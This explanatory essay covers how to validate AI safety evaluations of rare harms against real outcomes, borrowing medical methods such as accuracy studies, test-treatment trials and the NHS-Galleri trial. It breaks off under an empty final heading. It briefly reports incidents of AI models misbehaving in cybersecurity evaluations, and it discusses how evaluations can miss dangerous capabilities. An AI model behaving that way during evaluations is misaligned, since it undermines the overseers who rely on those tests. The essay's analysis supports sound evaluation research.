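# Validating evaluations of rare harms against real outcomes

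## What it means to validate a test against outcomes

Validating a test against outcomes means judging it by what happens afterwards. Investigators compare the test's results with the harm that later occurs, or run a trial to learn whether using the test reduces harm to people. Medicine has done this the longest, mostly with tests for disease. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem of showing that their own tests, which they call evaluations, can be trusted. Before releasing a model, they test whether it can cause certain harms and whether it would, and then decide whether it is safe enough to release.

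Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with the model in September, is a typical case. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached its CB-1 level, which concerns making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. It also rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, as low.

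These evaluations measure different things. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a paper on safety testing for ordinary users, separates capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (how it tends to behave). Other tests measure how well safeguards withstand attempts to get past them. The Opus 5.5 card covers all three. Anthropic tested the model's skill at cyberattacks, how often it refused malicious requests, and whether anyone could find a serious jailbreak, which is a prompt written to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also has separate chapters for capabilities and safeguards.

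Events as well as test scores can change such a verdict. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the company's most capable general-access model as posing very low alignment risk. By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity evaluations. The revision looks reasonable, and it suggests that the earlier evaluations had missed something. It is hard to say how much else they miss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between evaluation results and real-world harm among the field's unsolved problems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on benchmarks does not by itself reliably predict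 how a model behaves in the world.

### Three claims about a test

Someone who calls a test "validated" may mean that it measures the same thing each time (repeatability), that it sorts true cases from the rest (accuracy), or that people who use it end up with less harm (usefulness).

Medicine has separate names for roughly these claims. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the United States drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, uses "analytical validation" for a test's technical performance under a fixed protocol, and warns that this "is not validation of the item's usefulness". "Clinical validation" establishes that the test identifies or predicts what it is supposed to. "Clinical utility" is the conclusion that using the test leads to a net improvement in health. (The glossary's definition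 of utility also admits tests that merely provide useful information, which is a looser standard than less harm.)

Outcomes can be used to check a test's accuracy and usefulness, but not its repeatability. A laboratory checks repeatability by measuring the same blood sample twice and comparing the results, which does not require knowing what happened to the patient. An AI developer can similarly run one evaluation several times on one model. It is useful to know that the scores agree, but a virology quiz could produce the same score every time and still be unrelated to whether anyone builds a weapon.

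A test can also be accurate without being useful. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for clinicians, gives the example of a patient with typical angina, the chest pain that comes with exertion. Before any test, the patient's probability of having coronary artery disease is about 0.90. An abnormal exercise test raises it to 0.98, and a normal one lowers it to 0.76. Most physicians would begin treatment even at 0.76, so for them the result would not change the patient's treatment. The primer's rule is that a clinician should order a test only if the result could change what the clinician does and the change would benefit the patient.

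Likewise, if an evaluation finds a dangerous capability but the developer keeps the safeguards and release date it had already planned, the evaluation has prevented no harm, however accurate it was. In medicine, the direct way to check whether a test is useful is a test-treatment trial, which randomly assigns people to different tests and compares their health afterwards.

### The two-by-two table

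To check a test's accuracy, investigators apply it to a set of cases and use another method, called the reference standard, to find out which cases really have the condition. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), the checklist that medical journals use for studies of test accuracy, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. Comparing the test's results with the reference standard gives four counts. The table below shows them for an imaginary test applied to one million cases, 100 of which have the condition.

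| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test flags the case** | 90 (true positives) | 49,995 (false positives) | 50,085 |
| **Test clears the case** | 10 (false negatives) | 949,905 (true negatives) | 949,915 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures can all be read off it:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the test flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
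- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it clears: 949,905 of 999,900, or 95%.
- The *base rate* is how common the condition is among everything tested: 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 90 of 50,085, or about 1 in 560.

The last figure surprises most people, because a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity sounds like a good one. Bayes' theorem gives the general relation. With base rate p,

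positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because nearly everything tested is a non-case and the test wrongly flags 5% of non-cases. At a base rate of 1 in 10, two of every three flags from the same test would be true. At 1 in 10,000, specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.991% for half the flags to be true.

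The flag is still informative. It multiplies the odds that a case is a true one by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05), but those odds start very low. Whether that is enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a human reviews the conversation, 560 reviews for each true case may be justified when the harm is grave. If the developer closes the user's account, it shuts out more than 550 innocent people for each dangerous one. Clinicians face the same tradeoff. According to the primer, many would treat a suspected clot in the lung at a probability of only 5 to 10% if they could not do the definitive test. The threshold could reasonably be even lower for a worse harm and a less burdensome precaution.

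Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is nearly useless here. The imaginary test is right about 95% of the time, but clearing every case untested would be right 99.99% of the time.

The table requires a cut-off, a score above which a result counts as a flag. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to report the cut-off, their reasons for it, and whether they fixed it in advance. AI developers do not always make theirs clear, and without a clear cut-off nobody can later count an evaluation as right or wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November release, Mowshowitz agreed that the new model had not reached the CB-2 threshold but asked what higher number would have put it there.

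The columns can also contain errors, because reference standards are sometimes wrong. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out that investigators can seldom determine the true condition with certainty, so most studies measure only how well the test and the reference standard agree. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues had a language model grade 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude in December 2025. It rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions on a four-step scale from none to severe. When the researchers compared its grades with human labels, over 95% were within one step. Those labels were the reference standard, and the people who assigned them had only the transcripts.

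That check is weaker when the harm is rare. The grader rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly marked 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of that figure. The check could miss them because it counts ratings one step apart as agreement.

When a test measures a capability, the reference standard may be a better attempt at the same task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and working procedures, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. An evaluator who had cleared the model based on the 5% result would have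 recorded a false negative. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper bound.

A test's sensitivity and specificity also change from one setting to another. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. In their example, one study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. Another study tried the test on the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If about 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be correct 78% of the time by the first study's figures, but only 50% by the second's.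 The same test did better in the hospital study because that study included few borderline cases, which are the ones that tests tend to get wrong.

### Persons, conversations and releases

Building a table of cases requires deciding what counts as a case. For AI systems, a case could be a person who uses the model, a single conversation, or a whole model release.

There are many more conversations to study than people. Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, which they consider conservative, and estimate that about 76,000 of them would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs. Studying people gets closer to the harm, since small distortions can add up over months of use, but it is also harder. For privacy reasons, the researchers studied only single transcripts and could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

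Model releases are scarce. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup by the trade site TecAdmin, lists eight from four companies in what it calls one of the busiest months yet, and two of the eight are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Even at eight a month, 10,000 releases would take about a century.

The base rate also depends on the unit, so we can't say how rare a harm is without naming the unit. If a harm arises in 1 conversation in 10,000, a person who has 1,000 conversations a year has a nearly 10% chance of encountering it that year, assuming the conversations are independent (which they are not quite). In a release with 100 million conversations a day, the harm is practically certain to occur, so the sensible question is how often it will happen.

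Evaluators can easily gather evidence on one unit and draw a conclusion about another. A filter that flags dangerous conversations classifies each one separately, so its developer can fill a table with millions of entries. The verdict that a model falls short of CB-2 applies to a release, so each release adds only one entry. Good results for the filter therefore do not show that the verdict is accurate.

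### Harmful output and harm to people

The columns also need to be defined carefully, because a harmful output and a harm are different events. A model may give dangerous instructions that nobody follows, or advice that looks harmless in the transcript but later does damage.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that evaluators measure how much a model increases its users' ability to do harm, rather than whether it ever emits dangerous content. This is an improvement, but a greater ability to do harm doesn't necessarily lead to an attack, because most people who could do serious damage never try.

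Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish potential disempowerment from what they call actualized disempowerment. They identify the latter by signs in the conversation that the user adopted a false belief and acted on it, or regretted an action. Some users had sent messages that the AI drafted and came back to write things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They consider these probable lower bounds, since a person who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it. Even these figures come from transcripts, and nobody checked them against events in the users' lives.

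A developer can count millions of model outputs, but the harms themselves happen where it can't observe them. Validating a test against the gravest harms, such as a mass-casualty attack, is harder still because they are rare, perhaps so rare that they have not happened yet. Researchers usually make up for a shortage of cases by running an experiment that produces more, but they must not cause these harms deliberately to see whether the test would have predicted them.

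## How medicine validates diagnostic tests

Doctors can study tests for a disease without causing it, because people fall ill anyway, often in large numbers. Researchers can usually find out later who had the disease and who died of it. Even so, they rarely run test-treatment trials, which measure whether using a test makes people healthier. Most of the evidence comes from accuracy studies instead. Where no test-treatment trial exists, many assessors estimate the test's effect on health by combining accuracy studies with trials of the treatment, an approach called linked evidence.

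### Accuracy studies

Investigators enrol patients, give each one both the test and the reference standard, and fill in the two-by-two table. *How to read a paper*, a *BMJ* guide for doctors, advises comparing a new test with an established gold standard "in an appropriate spectrum of subjects". The simplest way to get that spectrum, including borderline cases, is to enrol every eligible patient in the order they come to the clinic.

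Whoever reads the test should not know the result of the reference standard, and vice versa. A pathologist who knows that a patient's smear was abnormal may look harder at her biopsy, or diagnose disease when the slide is unclear. The two methods will then agree more often than they should. The problem is worse when the test result is part of the reference standard, because the test is then partly compared with itself.

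Everyone in the study also needs to receive the reference standard, which is often difficult when it is invasive. Elie and Coste used data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear followed by colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. Only women with a visible abnormality had a biopsy. This is reasonable care, but the study would have counted a woman as healthy if colposcopy missed her lesion.

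Checking mainly the people who test positive can badly distort estimates of a test's accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy*, an appraisal sheet from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford, gives an example of a dementia test that flags 390 of 1,000 people, of whom 240 have dementia. Of the 610 people it clears, 10 have dementia. Its sensitivity is therefore 96% and its specificity 80%. If investigators fully assessed everyone who tested positive but only one in ten of those who tested negative, they would expect to find 1 missed case and 60 people without dementia among the 61 negatives they checked. The test would then appear to have a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 29%. If the investigators picked the 61 at random, they can correct the figures by counting each of them ten times. If doctors chose whom to send for assessment, there may be no good correction.

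An AI developer whose reviewers read only the conversations that a filter flags is in a worse position still, because it can calculate the filter's positive predictive value but can't estimate the filter's sensitivity.

An imperfect reference standard can also make a good test look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, the reference standard detects only 80 of them, and a new test detects all 100 with no false alarms. An accuracy study would count the other 20 cases as false positives and calculate a positive predictive value of 80% for the new test, when the true value is 100%. Such a study cannot show that a new test is better than its reference standard, because it counts every disagreement as the new test's error.

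Investigators have several ways to deal with this, none of them fully satisfactory. They can combine several methods into one standard, or ask a panel of experts to decide each case from all the available information. They can also use a statistical model to estimate the errors of both methods, though the estimates depend on how often they assume the two make the same mistake. Rechecking only the cases where the methods disagree leaves their shared mistakes in place, so it tends to make the test look more accurate than it is.

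Researchers can also wait to see who becomes ill. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, did this for Galleri, GRAIL's blood test for many kinds of cancer. The test checks for chemical patterns in DNA that tumours shed into the blood, and predicts which organ the DNA came from. The researchers could not scan and biopsy tens of thousands of people who felt well, so they looked participants up in England's cancer registry. They counted someone as a case if the registry recorded a new cancer within 12 months of the blood sample. Out of 197,146 tests over three annual rounds, 1,801 were positive, and 937 of those were from people who counted as cases, giving a positive predictive value of 52%. Specificity was 99.55% and sensitivity was 30.7%.

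The registry was an imperfect standard. It records only new cancers, so a positive result in someone whose old cancer had returned counted as a false positive. When Neal and colleagues reclassified these recurrences, the first round's positive predictive value rose from 58.0% to 60.4%. The 12-month limit had a larger effect. Of the 303 people with false positives in the first round, 54 received a cancer diagnosis during the next two rounds, 44 of them where the test had predicted. The other ten are roughly the number expected by chance, since about 3% of all participants received a diagnosis over those two rounds. Many of the 44 probably already had cancer when the test flagged them.

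The one-year limit could also make the test look better than it was. If the test missed a cancer that then caused no symptoms for more than a year, the study counted the result as a correct negative. But a cancer that began a month after the blood sample counted as a miss. The researchers could not tell these situations apart, so they report "episode sensitivity", the share of cancers diagnosed within the year that the test had flagged.

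### Test-treatment trials

A test-treatment trial avoids the problem of the reference standard because it compares patients' health rather than their diagnoses. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic form. Investigators randomly assign patients to test A or test B, and a rule set in advance links each result to a treatment. For example, patients who test positive might have surgery while the rest have standard care. The rule can be a strict algorithm or simply require doctors to take the result into account. The investigators then measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival, illness or quality of life.

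One arm of a trial may involve no test. In the British MRC-CUBE trial, doctors tested one group of patients with indigestion for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, gave eradication treatment to those who had it, and gave the rest drugs to suppress stomach acid. Everyone in the other group got the acid-suppressing drugs without a test. The outcome was whether patients were free of symptoms 12 months later.

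Most participants in such a trial tell the investigators nothing about which test is better. If both tests would give a patient the same result, the patient gets the same treatment in either arm and can expect the same outcome. Only people whose treatment depends on the arm can contribute to the effect:

difference between arms = share of people whose treatment differs × average effect of the difference on them.

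(This assumes that the tests themselves do neither good nor harm. A painful test, or one whose results take a month, can affect everybody.)

Suppose two tests disagree in 5% of patients, and following the better test lowers those patients' risk of death by 10 percentage points. In a trial that enrolls all patients, the average risk falls by only half a point. The number of participants a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference it must detect, so this trial would need about 400 times as many people as one that enrolls only the patients whose results disagree.

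Investigators can run that smaller trial by giving everyone both tests and randomising only the patients whose results disagree. In the example, they would have to test 20 people for each one they randomised, but the total tested would still be about a twentieth of the number the ordinary trial would need. Hot and colleagues cite the FOAM study of 1,163 women with fertility problems, each of whom had two tests for blocked fallopian tubes. When the results conflicted, doctors followed one chosen at random, and the researchers counted pregnancies over the next 12 months. The design only works if a patient can have both tests without one affecting the other. Doctors also learn which patients had conflicting results and may treat them differently. Researchers can partly avoid this by doing both tests on everyone and disclosing only one result, chosen at random.

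A trial that finds no difference is hard to interpret because the new test may be no more accurate than the old one, doctors may have ignored its results, or the treatment may not work. The basic design can't distinguish these explanations because no patient gets both tests.

Such trials are also scarce. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues, 2017) searched a large register for trials published between 2004 and 2007, excluding tests used for screening or monitoring, and found 103. That is about 26 a year for all of diagnostic medicine, and there was evidence that the search was nearly complete. Only 53 of the 103 measured patients' health as a primary outcome, and in 22 of those the measure was a short-term clinical response or disease status. Another 38 measured aspects of care, such as which treatment doctors chose or how soon they gave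 it.

The trials were mostly weak. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues judged 101 of the 103 to be at risk of bias by the usual criteria. Five trials blinded patients to which test had guided their care, and four blinded clinicians. A quarter lost or excluded more than 10% of their participants, compared with about a tenth of treatment trials. Trials of tests generally need to be larger than treatment trials because of dilution, but these had a median of 166 people in each arm, against 425 for treatment trials of the same period.

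Many trials were rated "at risk of bias" because their reports did not say enough to judge, and the rating does not mean that the results were wrong. Only two trials, for example, described an inadequate method of randomisation, while 42 did not make the method clear. The trials are also about 20 years old, and reporting has improved since then.

In one case, however, the reviewers could show that an error had reversed the result. The trial compared two policies for women about to start fertility treatment. Under one, every woman first had a laparoscopy, a surgical inspection of the pelvis. Under the other, the selective policy, women had one only if insemination had failed. The investigators counted how many women changed treatment, but divided by the number who had a laparoscopy instead of the number randomised. They reported a change in 13 of 23 women (56%) under the selective policy and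 31 of 64 (48%) under the other. Among all 77 women in each group, the figures were 17% and 40%. The published analysis had left out every woman in the selective group who became pregnant through insemination, the women for whom the policy had worked best.

Blinding may not be a complete remedy. In a trial of suspected clots in the lung, investigators outside the patients' care interpreted a first set of tests to keep doctors unaware of the test. When the result was negative, the patient had a sham scan and the doctor received a fake report. This protected the comparison but removed the doctor's judgment, which a test's effect depends on in practice. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues conclude that smaller observational studies and modelling may sometimes be more valid than a trial whose biases cannot be controlled. This is a fair conclusion, though they add that researchers urgently need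 to establish how valid the linked-evidence alternative is.

Siontis and colleagues (2014) reviewed 50 test-treatment trials from leading general medical journals and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes*.

### Linked evidence

When no trial covers both testing and treatment, assessors can estimate their combined effect from separate studies of each. Suppose doctors test 100,000 people, 1% of whom have a disease. A new test raises sensitivity from 60% to 80% but lowers specificity from 99% to 98%. Separate trials have found that treatment cuts deaths among people with the disease from 20% to 10%.

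| | Old test | New test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases found, out of 1,000** | 600 | 800 | +200 |
| **Deaths among cases found (10%)** | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| **Deaths among cases missed (20%)** | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| **All deaths from the disease** | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| **False positives, out of 99,000 healthy people** | 990 | 1,980 | +990 |

The new test finds 200 more cases and averts 20 deaths, but it also produces 990 more false positives, or about 50 for each death averted. If follow-up tests or treatment killed 2% of those healthy people, the benefit would disappear.

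This estimate would be very hard to confirm directly. In a trial with 100,000 people in each arm, the expected number of deaths would be 140 in one arm and 120 in the other, and chance alone would typically shift that difference of 20 by about 16. The linked estimate needs only an accuracy study and a treatment trial, both of which can be far smaller because a much larger share of their participants can be people who have the disease.

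The calculation assumes that the accuracy figures hold for the people doctors will test, that doctors act on the results, and that the treatment helps the 200 extra cases as much as it helped the patients in the treatment trials. The last assumption is the easiest to overlook, because those trials enrolled patients whom the old test had found.

Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) argue that measuring accuracy is enough to evaluate a new test if it is about as sensitive as the old one and is either safer or more specific (*When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test, and When Do We Need Randomized Trials?*). Doctors will then be treating much the same cases as before, so the existing treatment trials still apply, and the new test benefits people by sparing them a harmful procedure or a false alarm.

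If the new test is more sensitive, it finds extra cases, and these may respond differently to treatment. Lord, Irwig and Simes would then wait for randomised trials of treatment in the cases that the new test detects, unless there is good reason to think that the test picks up the same kind of disease or that treatment works equally well across the whole range of severity.

The test in the table does not meet their main condition. Its 200 extra cases might be mostly mild ones that the old test missed because there was little to find. If treatment cut deaths among them from 4% to 2%, the new test would avert 4 deaths instead of 20, with the same 990 extra false positives. It could also avert more than 20, if earlier cases are easier to cure. An accuracy study of any size cannot show which is true.

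The bodies that advise health systems on what to pay for disagree about how far to trust such estimates. Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, examined seven agencies with detailed guidance on tests. All seven prefer direct evidence from studies that follow patients from test to outcome, and all agree that accuracy alone does not show that a test is effective. When direct evidence is missing, four accept linked evidence: England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in the United States, Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee and the Dutch Zorginstituut Nederland. Germany's IQWiG and Sweden's SBU rely mainly on direct evidence, and IQWiG may commission new research to get it. Both may consider indirect evidence, but neither explains how it would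 use such evidence to judge effectiveness. The seventh agency, Canada's CADTH, has published a guide only to economic evaluation.

The four agencies that accept linked evidence do not all assemble it the same way. NICE uses formal models similar to the table above but with more steps. The Australian committee describes a written chain of argument, in which assessors look for evidence on each link and then ask whether adjoining links concern similar patients. The committee calls this similarity "transitivity". Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues found no guidance from any agency on what to do when linked and direct evidence disagree.

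In practice, the evidence linking a test's accuracy to patient outcomes is often weak. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* (Shinkins, Yang and colleagues, 2017) examined 22 British assessments that combined a review of accuracy studies with an economic model. Fifteen reported some evidence on what happened to patients after the test, but only three had enough to pool. Seven assessments covered tests that family doctors might use, and most of those found little evidence on accuracy from family practice.

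Shinkins and colleagues also found that most models involving several tests treated the results as independent. Two tests that each miss 20% of cases would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if both failed on the same patients. Anyone who combines several safeguards or evaluations on an AI system and multiplies their failure rates is making the same assumption.

### The NHS-Galleri trial

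Researchers have evaluated the Galleri blood test in both an accuracy study and a large randomised trial. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. GRAIL funded the trial and was responsible for its design, conduct and analysis, in collaboration with a Cancer Research UK trials unit. An independent committee monitored the data.

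The investigators invited about 1.5 million people in England aged 50 to 77 and randomised 142,250 of them. All participants gave blood at the first visit, and the investigators invited them back for two more annual samples. The laboratory tested the samples from the 71,122 people in the intervention arm and stored those from the 71,128 in the control arm untested. Nurses told anyone with a positive result and referred them for urgent investigation in the National Health Service. Both arms continued with their usual care, including existing cancer screening. Nobody heard about a negative result, so most participants never learned which arm they were in, which few test-treatment trials have achieved.

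The primary endpoint was the rate of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, when they have grown or spread substantially, among 12 types that cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. A useful screening test should lower that rate by catching some of these cancers earlier, but this test did not lower it. After three rounds of screening and at least 12 months of further follow-up, 706 people in the intervention arm and 688 in the control arm had received such a diagnosis. The ratio of the two rates was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14).

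The result is informative because the trial was so large. Its confidence interval is hard to reconcile with a reduction in late-stage cancers of more than 8%, whereas a computer simulation run before the trial had projected about 20%. That simulation was a form of linked evidence, since it combined assumptions about how well the test detects tumours with others about how fast tumours grow. Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge that it projected "a larger and quicker stage shift than observed". The test's accuracy was close to what an earlier North American study had found, so the prediction failed even though the accuracy figures it was based on held up.

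The results for stage IV alone were more encouraging. Across the 12 cancer types, 342 people in the intervention arm and 397 in the control arm had a stage IV diagnosis, a rate ratio of 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00). The ratio fell from 0.91 in the first round to 0.78 in the second and 0.74 in the third. The intervention arm also had fewer cancers diagnosed after an emergency admission (225 against 286). But it had more stage III cancers (360 against 287), and that increase was larger than the decrease in stage IV.

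Whether this counts as a benefit depends on how well stage at diagnosis works as a surrogate outcome, here a stand-in for death. Sasieni and colleagues chose late-stage cancer because it matters clinically and investigators can measure it years sooner than deaths, but they accept that its value as a surrogate may vary with the type of cancer and the kind of screening. They now suggest that combining stages III and IV may have hidden a real gain, with some cancers found at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV. Charles Swanton, the trial's co-chief investigator, makes the case more strongly in the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First results announced from trial of blood test for cancer*. He describes "a real gulf in outlook" between many patients diagnosed at stage IV and those diagnosed sooner, whom doctors can more often hope to cure.

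Despite that gap in survival, diagnosing a cancer at an earlier stage does not necessarily save a life. A test can find a tumour a year earlier, at a lower stage, in a patient who then dies on the same day they would have anyway. Some of the additional early cancers might also never have caused trouble. In the intervention arm, 3,637 people were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 3,400 in the control arm. Sasieni and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much of the excess is earlier detection and how much is overdiagnosis. They think overdiagnosis is unlikely, because in earlier studies people with cancer who tested positive had survival in line with population averages, even when the cancer was at an early stage.

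Another reason for caution is that the stage IV figures are only descriptive, because the analysis plan ended formal testing once the primary endpoint failed. Their interval is also not adjusted for the number of comparisons. The steady improvement from round to round is what we would expect from a real effect, and it is a good reason to keep following the participants, but it is not yet enough to conclude that the test saves lives.

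The investigators will analyse cancer deaths three and six years after the final trial visit. The last visits took place around July 2024, so the results should be due in about 2027 and 2030. Even with more than 142,000 participants and a disease that kills a large share of the population, the trial may not show whether the test prevents cancer deaths, because it was not designed to be large enough to detect a difference in them.

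### AI medical devices

Few of the AI products already in medical use have had comparable testing. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials and publications connected with every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a registered trial, 12 had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose primary endpoint was something patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life. Those three are counted whether or not patients did better.

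Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another surrogate, and manufacturers sponsored 32. Regulatory rules largely explain this pattern. Most of the devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may never have had an outcome trial either.

The count of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries and searched the literature by device and manufacturer name, so they could have missed a trial that began after authorisation or that described the product differently. The epocrates summary for clinicians, *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), points out that the census also leaves out any studies that manufacturers ran but never disclosed. The 34 are also not all of the same quality.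 Abulibdeh and colleagues call them prospective in the abstract but class four as retrospective in their breakdown.

Many more devices have evidence of some kind. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports on an analysis of 903 devices, of which 505 (55.9%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. The two findings are compatible because a clinical performance study may measure only accuracy. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices, and the census found registered trials for three of those radiology devices.

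## How many cases are needed as harm becomes rarer

Even the NHS-Galleri trial may be too small to show an effect on cancer deaths. Many of the harms that worry AI developers are far rarer than cancer deaths, and the number of cases an evaluator must study rises roughly in proportion to a harm's rarity. The number also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Showing that a harm is rarer than some limit takes the fewest cases. Measuring what share of harms a test catches takes more than ten times as many, and showing that one policy causes less harm than another usually takes even more.

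### Bounding a harm rate

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and sees no harm. If the true harm rate is p, each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

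p ≈ 3/n.

If an evaluator runs n trials and sees no harm, they can claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it for doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 trials without harm, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000.

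The bound means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

The rule also assumes that no harms are observed. With one harm in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to 6.3/n. An evaluator who runs exactly 30,000 trials and sees one harm cannot claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, even if the true rate is well under that.

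### Comparing two groups

Bounding a rate does not show that a test or a safeguard reduces harm. For that, investigators need two groups, and they need enough harm in both to tell the rates apart. Hot, Benda and colleagues (2022), in *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

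Here p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates the investigators expect in the two groups, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

If a safeguard halves a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, then p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00005, and the formula gives about 470,000 people in each group. When a harm is rare, the formula for a halving simplifies to about 47/p₁ people per group. The trial therefore needs about 47 harms in the group without the safeguard and 24 in the group with it, however rare the harm is, and it has to enrol enough people to observe that many.

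Smaller effects are much harder to detect. In the linked-evidence example from medicine, a better test lowered deaths from 140 to 120 per 100,000. Those deaths are 14 times as common as a harm of 1 in 10,000. But a trial to confirm the difference would need even more people, about 510,000 in each group, because the test prevents only a seventh of the deaths instead of half.

Investigators must also guess the harm rate before they start. If they plan for 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 40,000, their trial will be a quarter of the size it should be. Hot and colleagues address a similar problem in diagnostic trials, where investigators often have only a weak estimate of the share of patients who have the disease. They propose estimating that share partway through the trial and recalculating the sample size, without looking at which group is doing better.

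### Estimating sensitivity

If an evaluator wants to know a test's sensitivity instead, only the harms count. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs roughly

number of harms = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d².

For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this comes to 35 harms, including any that the test missed. If the harm occurs in 1 case in 10,000, the evaluator must follow about 350,000 cases to see 35. The formula slightly understates the uncertainty at such small numbers. If the test flagged 32 of the 35 harms, an exact calculation would put its sensitivity between about 77% and 98%.

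The table shows how the three requirements grow.

| Harm rate | Clean trials needed to show that the rate is lower | People in each group needed to detect a halving | Cases to follow to estimate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 300 | 4,700 | 3,500 |
| **1 in 10,000** | 30,000 | 470,000 | 350,000 |
| **1 in 1,000,000** | 3 million | 47 million | 35 million |

Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity, because nearly all cases are harmless. A developer can measure precisely how often its filter interrupts harmless conversations while knowing almost nothing about how many dangerous ones it misses.

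For a catastrophe that has never happened, the evaluator has no harms to count, so the test's sensitivity is undefined. Following more cases does not help until one of them ends in the catastrophe. Evaluators can add artificial cases and count how many the test detects, but this measures only its sensitivity to artificial cases.

### What a clean result is worth

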